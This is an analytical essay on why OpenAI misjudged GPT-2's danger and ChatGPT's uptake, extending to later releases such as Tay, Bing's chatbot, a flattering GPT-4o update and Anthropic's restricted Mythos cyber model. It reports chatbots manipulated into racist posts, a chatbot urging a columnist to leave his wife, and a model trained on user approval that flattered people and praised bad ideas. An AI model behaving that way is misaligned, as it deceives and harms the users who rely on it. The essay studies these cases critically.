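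The argument does not cover every misuse, however. Simon and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from rich democracies and treat scams and identity theft as separate problems. Some schemes are also limited by a shortage of text. In Eric Zelikman's example from 2019, people flooded an American regulator with near-identical comments. They could submit comments at almost no cost, but they lacked varied wording.

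Researchers were also still arguing about the political effects years later. Before the 2024 American elections, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, described two camps. One expected a flood of misinformation, and the other thought there might be more of it but with little effect. Simon and Altay again took the second position in *Generative AI and elections*. They had co-written the earlier commentary, so this is not an independent second opinion.

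Overlooking what people lack also helps explain one of the surprises about ChatGPT. Propagandists have text and need readers, but a student with an essay due already has a teacher who must read it and needs only the text. Office workers who owe someone a report are in the same position. Writing is the hard part for these people, so a free program that does it for them is very useful. OpenAI's safety check, which compared ChatGPT's outputs with GPT-3.5's, again assessed what the model could write, and this time it led staff to underestimate the public response.

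Developers also never have a complete list of a model's capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Clark wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that neither the company nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what it could do, and that nobody therefore knew the full range of plausible misuses. A developer who works only from known capabilities can thus exaggerate the misuses it foresees and miss others.

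### How much could anyone have predicted?

Perhaps OpenAI's staff made no particular mistake, and the first week of a product that spreads by word of mouth is hard to forecast. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this idea by releasing the same products several times over, which can't be done with a real launch.

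The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their choices were used to measure each song's quality, meaning how much this audience liked it when they couldn't see what others had chosen. Other visitors could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every world started with all the songs at zero downloads, and its visitors saw only their own world's counts.

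The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of all downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song took 2 percent of downloads in one world, 3 percent in another and 10 percent in a third, the differences would be 1, 8 and 7 percentage points, and the average about 5.3. A score near zero would mean that a song's success depended only on the song and the audience.

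Seeing other people's choices made the results more unequal and less predictable. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose alone, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs sorted by popularity, so that visitors noticed the counts more, both effects grew. Quality still mattered at the extremes, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

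Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts may fail to predict hits even when they judge quality well and know the audience, because part of the outcome is decided only once people start copying each other. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity counts so that visitors saw unpopular songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

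Something similar plausibly happened with ChatGPT. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the release, and each one showed readers both what the program could do and that other people were using it. News of a million sign-ups did the same. Growth of this kind depends heavily on how many others each new user brings in. If 1,000 people try a product and each new user brings in an average of 1.5 others, the tenth round of newcomers contains about 58,000 people. If the average is 2, it contains about a million. Nobody can measure that average in advance, and a forecaster who guesses 1.5 when it is really 2 will underestimate the tenth round by a factor of 18.

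This also makes the staff's guesses look more reasonable than they did in hindsight. Suppose that a fair assessment in November 2022 gave ChatGPT an 80 percent chance of attracting 30,000 people in its first week, a 15 percent chance of 200,000 and a 5 percent chance of 2 million. The best single guess would have been 30,000, but the average across the three outcomes is 154,000, and a 5 percent chance of 2 million would have justified some preparation. On this view, the individual bets were defensible, but it was a mistake to plan as if the most likely outcome were the only one.

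Investors deal with the same problem by making many bets, an option that a company releasing a single chatbot doesn't have. Rosenberg told a conference in 1994 that uncertainty about new technologies is one reason venture capitalists spread their investments, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*.

But I doubt luck explains most of what happened. The songs competed for shares of a fixed audience, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how large an audience will be when a product has few rivals. The effect of early luck should also fade, yet ChatGPT was still gaining users almost four years later, which is hard to attribute to a lucky week on Twitter. Like the best songs, ChatGPT seems likely to have done well in nearly every world, though perhaps more slowly in some.

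Unpredictability affects the GPT-2 case differently. People who misuse a model don't need to follow each other's taste, so the copying mechanism matters less. But if OpenAI's staff had privately put the chance of serious misuse at 20 percent, there may have been no forecasting error.

### Which explanation predicts both errors?

The table sets each explanation against the two cases.

| Explanation | GPT-2: expected too much harm | ChatGPT: expected too few users |
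|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No, it predicts too little alarm | Yes, in part |
| Curse of knowledge | Yes, if staff credited attackers with their own skills | Yes, if staff assumed the technology was old news |
| Attention to capability | Yes, because the improvement was large but hard to use | Yes, because the improvement was small but easy to use |
| Threat model that ignores misusers' needs | Yes | Only for effects such as homework |
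| Inherent unpredictability | Allows a miss in either direction | Accounts for its size |

Attention to capability has an advantage over the other explanations because it predicts the direction of the error from what can be observed before the release. A developer who judges by capability should expect too much when a model improves sharply but remains awkward to use, and too little when an existing model becomes easy to use. The threat-model explanation is largely the same idea applied to misuse, since a list of feared harms based on what a model can write leaves out everything else a misuser needs.

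Some evidence from the time also supports this explanation. OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT's safety by its outputs, and according to Greg Brockman, they expected the public to get excited about GPT-4, which was the bigger jump in capability. This is better evidence than a theory's fit with the result, because it suggests how people were thinking before they knew what would happen.

Still, two cases are very few, and people discuss these two together because they contrast. Almost any theory with an adjustable part can be made to fit such a pair, as we saw with the curse of knowledge. If four explanations each start with a 25 percent chance of being the main one, and one makes the observed pair of errors twice as likely as each of the others does, the pair should raise that explanation's probability only to 40 percent. Three more pairs, equally favourable and independent of each other, would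 raise it to about 84 percent.

The two cases are also not independent, because both happened at OpenAI. Staff may have discounted dramatic forecasts in 2022 because the dramatic forecast of 2019 had come to so little. I know of no direct evidence for this, but it would produce the same pattern without any of the mechanisms above. Some of the people had also changed. Clark, who helped lead the discussion of GPT-2's dangers, had left to co-found Anthropic before ChatGPT existed. It is less puzzling that OpenAI's experts erred in opposite directions if they were partly different people, some more inclined to worry than others.

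Hindsight makes OpenAI's errors harder to judge. Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight as the curse of knowledge applied to the past. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and then blame sensible decisions that turned out badly. Anyone explaining OpenAI's errors today is in the position of the students who had seen the 1980 earnings. Many free chatbots had come and gone by 2022, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI predicted ChatGPT's success either, even though it seems obvious now that a free chatbot would be popular.

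The capability explanation would be in doubt if a developer greatly underestimated the response to a model that was new only in its much higher test scores and was offered to the same users through the same page. It would also be in doubt if developers regularly overestimated the response to making an old model easier to use.

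## Were the alarm and the understatement sincere forecasts?

OpenAI's staff probably believed what the company said in both cases, but the evidence is much better for ChatGPT than for GPT-2. Before ChatGPT's launch, employees privately bet on a small audience, and OpenAI provided too few servers for a large one. Nobody has published comparable private records from 2019, so outsiders have to judge whether the fear about GPT-2 was sincere from OpenAI's behavior, much of which would also fit a publicity campaign.

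### The publicity charge

Within days of the GPT-2 announcement, Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of using the model's supposed danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, described the dispute in an essay that Zeus News reproduces. He thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, because the big stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's post.

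OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo, according to The Next Web. Some news outlets also got limited access to a demo, Nolan reports. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Reporters could see that GPT-2's stories were striking, but a specialist could have told them how much better the stories were than those written by other laboratories' models.

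Withholding GPT-2 also made it more famous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the decision drew even more attention than the quality of the model's writing. Claims about a withheld model are also hard to debunk, because outsiders can't run it and see how often it fails. OpenAI ended the section of its post explaining the decision by saying that it was hiring.

OpenAI soon had a financial use for the attention. It was a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. On 11 March it announced a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and on 22 July Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion. By 29 August MIT Technology Review (2019) was describing OpenAI as a small for-profit laboratory that had "catapulted itself into the public eye" with GPT-2.

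Twenty-five days is very little time to design a new corporate structure, so OpenAI was almost certainly planning to seek capital when it announced the model. That gave it a motive to seek publicity, but it doesn't show that the company disbelieved the warning. The unicorn story might have impressed investors even without the warning.

Lipton added that OpenAI had done this before, when it won coverage in The New York Times for showing that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns behaviour its makers don't want. He considered that finding unsurprising. Even so, he thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and he found it plausible that GPT-2's fake articles had really worried them.

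### What would tell a stunt from a real worry?

The press campaign, the critics' main evidence, would probably have happened even if OpenAI had been sincere. The company said it wanted researchers to debate when they should publish their models, and that debate would have been hard to start without publicity. One of Shevlane's interviewees wanted to change the field's habits by setting a visible example. The Next Web, which harshly criticized the result, acknowledged that sending journalists information under embargo is normal practice.

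OpenAI's caveats are more informative. In a footnote to its post, OpenAI admitted that staff had chosen the sample stories by hand, which it called "some meta-cherry-picking". In May it published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting, covering all four sizes of GPT-2, so anyone could read the ordinary output of the versions it was still withholding. A company that only wanted to exaggerate GPT-2's powers would have had little reason to do this. But the samples came three months after the headlines, and few people who saw the headlines would have read the footnote.

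OpenAI later said it hadn't meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it just wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general. The post partly supports this, since it gives "concerns about large language models" as the reason for the decision. The Next Web still blamed OpenAI for the confusion, because half of the email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models. Reporters naturally combined the two into a story about one dangerous model.

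The announcement also damaged OpenAI's standing among researchers. Jack Clark recalled in 2024 that many saw the strategy as "weird marketing for a trinket", an offensive break with academic norms, or the work of clueless young people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

This ridicule would be good evidence that OpenAI was sincere if the company had expected it and gone ahead anyway, but the company may not have expected it. The damage to its reputation was also mainly among researchers, and investors may have been more impressed than put off.

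The results of the post don't show whether the alarm was sincere either, because a stunt can start a useful debate by accident and a sincere attempt to start one can fail. CSET judged that the post succeeded in prompting discussion of publication norms, whereas The Next Web thought the AI community had mostly argued about the press coverage. They can both be right, since the argument about headlines dominated the first weeks and the discussion of norms went on for longer.

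The private actions of OpenAI's staff are better evidence, because they could not win publicity. Shevlane's interviewees recalled worrying about GPT-2 well before the announcement, and OpenAI staff later privately raised their concerns with Connor Leahy, the student who had tried to copy GPT-2. That looks like real worry, although they could also have been protecting the company's lead or its new policy.

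But the accounts of the internal discussions are recollections. Messages from the winter of 2018–19 would be much more useful, especially if they included estimates of the chance of misuse or plans for the press. If staff had told each other that GPT-2 was harmless, the charge that OpenAI raised the alarm for publicity would be hard to rebut.

Clark and Miles Brundage, two of the post's seven authors, have both described the caution as genuine since leaving OpenAI. Clark's account is more persuasive because it is partly against his interest. After co-founding Anthropic, a company that often warns about AI, he wrote that he and his colleagues had reacted to GPT-2's "shininess and novelty" without understanding it deeply enough. His account is still not conclusive, because an honest mistake is easier to admit than a stunt.

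Clark also explains why the staff might have been so alarmed by a model that outsiders found unremarkable. OpenAI had begun to study how language models improve as developers make them larger, and when its staff looked at GPT-2, they also considered the larger models they could build next. If so, they may have been sincere about the danger and still have misled people. Readers of the headlines would have thought that OpenAI feared GPT-2 itself, when much of the fear concerned models that didn't exist yet.

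Critics can also apply the charge of marketing so broadly that no evidence could count against it. When OpenAI wrote in a 2025 post that its caution about GPT-2 had been excessive, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Nolan that the post felt like "marketing" and was a way to hype human-level AI. He may have been right about that post. But if critics call both a warning and its later dismissal marketing, we can't tell from that label what the company believed on either occasion.

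### Was the modesty about ChatGPT tactical?

Even if OpenAI privately expected ChatGPT to be a hit, the company may have called it a "research preview" to protect itself from blame for the program's errors, to avoid provoking rivals into hurrying, or to excuse a rushed launch. Each explanation predicts something that outsiders can check.

| Explanation for the modest framing | What it predicts | What happened |
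|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expected a hit and hid it | High private forecasts and plenty of servers | Low bets, and the site crashed |
| Protection from blame | Prominent warnings, and a label that outlasts the trial | Both |
| Keeping rivals calm | Restricted access and silence about user numbers | A free public page, and the company's president announced a million sign-ups |
| Cover for a hurried launch | Short notice and unfinished work | About two weeks' notice, with security tests still to do |

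The low bets and limited server capacity are hard to explain if the modesty was insincere. Staff who expected heavy demand would have had no reason to use a private betting pool to predict tens of thousands of users, and they would not have found a million sign-ups absurd. The crash is especially good evidence because it happened in public and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

OpenAI probably did not keep ChatGPT's capacity low on purpose to create a queue and make the product look desirable, since its researchers slept through the first crash after launch.

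People outside OpenAI also had reasons for low expectations. Dario Amodei, who led the development of GPT-3 before leaving to co-found Anthropic, later discussed the period with the journalist Ezra Klein. The blog post *Prompt to Claude for summarizing trancated transcript of Ezra Klien interview* reproduces part of the conversation, in which Amodei recalled that the models kept improving in 2021 and 2022 but drew "surprisingly little public attention". He began to wonder whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about something else. Amodei had no obvious reason to defend OpenAI, and if the public's indifference puzzled him, OpenAI's staff could sincerely have expected it to continue.

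After the launch, Sam Altman similarly said that ChatGPT's base model had been on the API for about ten months, though the wider public had hardly noticed it. The interview is excerpted in *My goal is to be helpful, harmless, and honest*, a page of links on the website MetaFilter.

OpenAI probably did want to protect itself from blame. Meta's Galactica had just failed publicly, and OpenAI's launch post listed ChatGPT's faults at length. ChatGPT's page still carried the words "Free Research Preview" in the spring of 2023, when it had tens of millions of users and OpenAI was selling subscriptions. Nobody at OpenAI could have thought of it as a small trial by then, so the label had become a disclaimer, whatever it was in November. But a company can want a disclaimer however many users it expects.

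The hurried launch also fits the "research preview" label, which accurately described a chatbot that OpenAI had shelved that autumn and then revived at short notice. Users could tell from the label that ChatGPT was unfinished, but not that OpenAI was releasing it then partly because it feared a competitor would release one first.

The idea that OpenAI was trying not to provoke its rivals has the least support. If so, it could have limited ChatGPT to approved customers, as it first did with GPT-3, or at least kept quiet about the number of sign-ups. In the published accounts, staff worry about being beaten by competitors but never about provoking them.

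The bets covered only the first week or so, and someone could sincerely expect a quiet first week while believing that chatbots would eventually transform the industry. Altman seems to have held roughly both views. OpenAI may therefore have been sincere about ChatGPT's immediate uptake and somewhat tactical in how little it said about the longer term.

### How the GPT-2 story returned in 2026

Critics revived the publicity charge in 2026, when AI companies again said that some of their models were too risky for general release. On 8 April, around the time Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, posted a link to a February 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026). One reader, who loved using OpenAI's programming tool Codex, suggested compiling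 a list of such "classic OpenAI moments" and complained that AI companies had overhyped their models for years.

People also used the old coverage against Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive and one of the industry's best-known voices on AI risk. The original documents support only part of the simplified story that he called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019 and has been raising false alarms ever since.

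Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's February 2019 post with six others, so he put his name to the concern about misuse and the decision to withhold the model. The post attributes no statement to him individually, and it doesn't call GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He is not among the eight people credited on the May update, which set out the staged release. In The Next Web's account, it is Clark who explains the decision to journalists and defends it on Twitter.

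As people repeated the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, they attributed it to more specific sources. Wired's headline, which Lipton quotes, described a text generator "That's Too Dangerous to Make Public" without attributing the judgment to anyone. A day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed it to GPT-2's creators, although the article went on to say, more accurately, that they were worried about misuse. The Hacker News title attributes it to OpenAI. A post that attributes it to Amodei narrows the source further, from a group of authors to one.

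Even with this correction, Amodei shares responsibility for a warning that turned out to be premature, and critics can fairly count that against his later warnings. But they should decide whether they are accusing him of poor forecasting or dishonesty. GPT-2 is evidence that he can overestimate danger only if he believed the warning. If it was a stunt, it is a reason to doubt his honesty but not much evidence about his forecasting skill, because he wasn't giving his real forecast.

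By November the same suspicion had spread to models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. In *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) asked whether the companies were issuing warnings or marketing their models. Some members of the public thought the companies were boasting again. But Liu also cited a news report, based on more than 20 insiders, that many employees were no longer sure the unreleased models could safely be made public, and that some feared their leaders would put profit first.

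The GPT-2 debate lacks this kind of evidence. Employees who complain anonymously about their leaders are unlikely to be part of a marketing plan, so their worry is probably sincere. They could still be mistaken, and their worry doesn't prove that the executives share it.

Amodei has also proposed measures that could cost Anthropic money. In September 2026 he called for limits on the pace of frontier AI development, and the company said in November that it had recently delayed training a model in order to strengthen its safeguards. But an industry-wide limit could also benefit companies that are already ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens the idea that they issue warnings to get rich, but they might also want influence or want their company to win.

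### Sincere and convenient at once

Publicity makes a decision to withhold a model harder to interpret, even when the developer is honest. In the rule given earlier, delay pays if the loss it is expected to avert, *p* × *r* × *L*, exceeds its cost, *C*. If withholding the model also brings useful publicity worth *B*, a developer that counts this benefit will delay if

*p* × *r* × *L* + *B* > *C*.

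In the same invented example as before, misuse would cause a loss of 100 units, and delaying release would avert 40 percent of that loss but have drawbacks equal to 1 unit. Without publicity, the developer withholds the model only if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 2.5 percent. If the publicity from withholding is worth 0.8 units, a chance above 0.5 percent is enough. If it is worth more than 1 unit, withholding is worthwhile even when the developer thinks misuse is impossible. So the more OpenAI stood to gain from headlines in 2019, the weaker its decision is as evidence of how worried it was.

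The benefit can also influence the developer's estimate of *p*, the chance of misuse. Clark wrote that OpenAI's staff had become "obsessed" with GPT-2 and its implications. People want what they build to be important, and a dangerous program is important. The staff could therefore have overestimated the danger while believing everything they said.

The low forecast for ChatGPT was convenient too. If the staff had taken the colleague who suggested a million users seriously, they would have needed more servers, more testing and probably a later date, and a competitor might have launched first. Expecting a small audience let them feel justified in releasing an unfinished chatbot in two weeks. The bets show that they sincerely expected few users, but not whether they would have questioned a less convenient forecast more.

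## Have other releases been misjudged in the same two ways?

Developers have often underestimated the response to a release, though they have more often misjudged what people would do with a model than how many would use it. They have clearly exaggerated a model's danger much less often. GPT-2 is still the best example, partly because a developer that holds a model back usually never learns what would have happened if it had been released. The closest parallel is Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Anthropic had far better evidence for its warning than OpenAI had in 2019, and the outcome so far is mixed.

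### Users the testers had not imagined

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised on 25 March and explained why Microsoft had been confident. Its Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users, and Microsoft wanted to see whether Tay could repeat that success with young Americans. Staff had filtered Tay's output, stress-tested it and tried it on varied groups of people. They had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the kind that a group of users organised.

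Meta's Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, lasted three days as a public demo in November 2022. Meta had good test results and warned on its website that the model could make things up. Visitors soon asked for articles that no scientist would need, such as a history of bears in space, and Galactica wrote them in the style of a reference work. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too large.

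ChatGPT had the same fault when OpenAI released it two weeks later, but the public loved it. One difference was that Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where invented facts are especially damaging. So a developer can disclose a model's main fault and still have little idea how people will react to the model.

Microsoft was surprised again in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In a post about the first week, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead the model to respond in a tone Microsoft had not intended, and admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. It then limited users to five questions a session. A user of a test version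 had already complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude.

Bing is also an example of the opposite error, overestimating uptake. Microsoft hoped to win searches from Google, and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. By January 2024, Bing's share of searches worldwide had risen by less than one point, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter.

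### Three surprises at OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, using its model GPT-4o. Users turned family photographs into cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. Sam Altman wrote that demand far exceeded OpenAI's already high expectations and that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models. OpenAI postponed access for free users and limited use by everyone else. A few days later, Altman said that a million people had signed up in a single hour, as many as in ChatGPT's first five days.

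By then OpenAI had more than two years of records on how people used ChatGPT and had sold image generators before, but it still badly underestimated demand. The case is also some evidence against the idea that developers misjudge releases because they focus on capability and neglect ease of use, since this release was largely an improvement in capability, offered to the same users on the same page. But ease of use improved too, because people could now upload a photograph and describe the change they wanted in ordinary words.

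The next surprise came a month later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April and the new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to its post-mortem of 2 May, the standard tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

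None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery. The company thought the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval can make a model more agreeable. The new signal weakened an older one that had kept this in check. A trial that asked users which version they preferred was poorly suited to catching the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

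On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so staff expected users to welcome the change, but many users were upset at losing a model whose manner they liked. Within about a day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much its qualities mattered to people. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which, given the size of ChatGPT's audience, meant hundreds of thousands of people.

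| Release | Grounds for confidence | What the developer missed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A popular Chinese chatbot and user studies | Organised abuse | Uptake: what people used it for |
| Galactica, 2022 | Test scores and a published warning | Visitors asking for nonsense | Uptake: what people used it for |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Internal tests and a limited trial | Very long, personal conversations | Capability and uptake |
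| Image generation, March 2025 | Years of usage records | The number of people who wanted it | Uptake: how many |
| Agreeable GPT-4o, April 2025 | Test scores and user preference | Flattery, and its effect on people seeking advice | Capability and societal effect |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Better scores for GPT-5 | Attachment to the old model | Uptake: what people valued |

Only the image generator was misjudged in much the same way as ChatGPT. In most of the other cases, the developer had tested the model with people who behaved roughly as expected, but a few of the many people who used it after release did not. This is partly because a launch reaches far more people than a trial. If one user in 10,000 would try a particular kind of abuse, a trial with 500 people has about a 5 percent chance of including such a user, while a launch that attracts a million people will include about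 a hundred.

### The chatbots of 2022 that stayed inside

Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both held them back. Google demonstrated its model LaMDA in May 2021 but opened only a restricted trial in August 2022. At a staff meeting that December, CNBC reported, Google's research chief Jeff Dean said the company had to be more conservative than a small start-up because false answers would damage its reputation. This was a sensible concern, since people rely on Google for facts, and it soon had some support. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

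Anthropic had a different worry, that releasing a model would speed up the development of more capable AI. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had narrowed.

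ChatGPT's release partly tested both fears. Its false answers hurt OpenAI's reputation far less than Google had feared a chatbot's errors would hurt its own, although OpenAI had much less reputation to lose. Anthropic was right that a popular chatbot would set off a race. Holding back its own chatbot delayed that race by a few months at most, and according to accounts of OpenAI's launch, OpenAI hurried partly because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot.

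### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to have similar models before long, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to fix as much as possible before then. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

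Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. OpenAI had set no comparable terms for GPT-2 in February 2019.

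Mythos continued a trend that others could see. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, such discoveries came in single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500, and Mythos later found thousands. This trend is not very reassuring if the next step is ten times the size of the last, though sceptics could take it to mean that Mythos was merely the next step.

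### What outsiders found

The strongest independent evidence came from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. On expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

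It failed a second simulation. A month later, a newer version completed the second simulation in three of ten attempts and the first in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). So a forecast based on the April results would already have been too low by mid-May.

These networks had nobody defending them, and Mythos faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown. An attacker needs to succeed against real defences, so the results show that Mythos can carry out such attacks but leave much of its real-world effect uncertain.

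In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Simon Willison describes checking one of Anthropic's examples. He looked up the fix in the program's public change history and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also cites maintainers of widely used software who had recently begun to receive many good AI-written bug reports, after months of worthless ones. He remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thinks Anthropic's caution is justified in this case.

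Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Bruce Schneier is a well-known security expert, so his objection carries weight, but the institute's direct comparison with other models is better evidence on this point. His complaint that Anthropic was withholding details is harder to answer. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, which is good practice but makes it impossible for outsiders to check most of the claims.

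Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified set-up. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, was also sceptical of the press coverage and of what the early tests had shown. If Marcus is right about the open-weight models, restricting Mythos prevented less harm than Anthropic hoped, just as copies of GPT-2 undermined OpenAI's delay.

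### From April to November

Six weeks after the announcement, the alarm looked exaggerated. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that officials in several countries had met banks to discuss the risk and that the White House was considering rules for new models. Many people in cybersecurity were calmer. TechCentral, which also carried the story, reported that some thought access to a model like Mythos would not immediately enable hacking operations.

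But May was too early to judge. The public still couldn't use Mythos, so the lack of a wave of attacks showed little about what a general release would have done. In an outside assessment, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, BISI had considered it realistic that the first three months would pass without a surge in large attacks, because only trusted organisations had access. BISI also expected people to find flaws faster than they could fix them.

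That second forecast came true quickly. In a 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Independent firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. But maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

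While withholding GPT-2 gave researchers time to think, which they could use more or less as they liked, withholding Mythos was useful mainly if people used the time to repair software. Those repairs depended on a limited number of people, who were often unpaid. An extra month with the model could even leave defenders with a longer list of known, unrepaired flaws. Anthropic gave two less worrying explanations for the low count of repairs: most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

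Anthropic also wrote in the May update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released one called Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards against using it to hack infrastructure or to ask about sensitive biology. A different model, Opus 4.8, answered questions about these subjects, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A small group of defenders got a version with fewer restrictions.

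In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw this as completing a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of the same people had been running since GPT-2. He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in between. The release was less of a reversal than he suggests. In April Anthropic had said it wanted to offer such models widely once it had safeguards, and Fable 5 was released without the abilities that had caused the alarm. Still, eighteen days is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved that fast or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

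By autumn the warning looked better founded. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published on 27 October, described an unusually high number of serious security incidents, with AI finding the flaws and helping hackers to exploit them. Some experts were calling the month "Black October". *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, reported that several groups had used an OpenAI model to find the month's most serious flaw, which was in software behind a great many websites. Others had therefore gained similar capabilities after about six months, as Anthropic had said they soon would.

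In mid-November seven large American organisations, including Microsoft, the aviation regulator and the National Security Agency, had outages within six days. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the country was not under systemic attack, but Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity expert, warned that worse was coming (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). All seven organisations denied that hackers were the cause. Most blamed a failed upgrade or repair (Parekh, 2026, *‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives, and It’s Here to Stay a While*). If they are right, part of the damage came from the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Anthropic had warned about attackers and had wanted such repairs, so this would be a harm it did not foresee.

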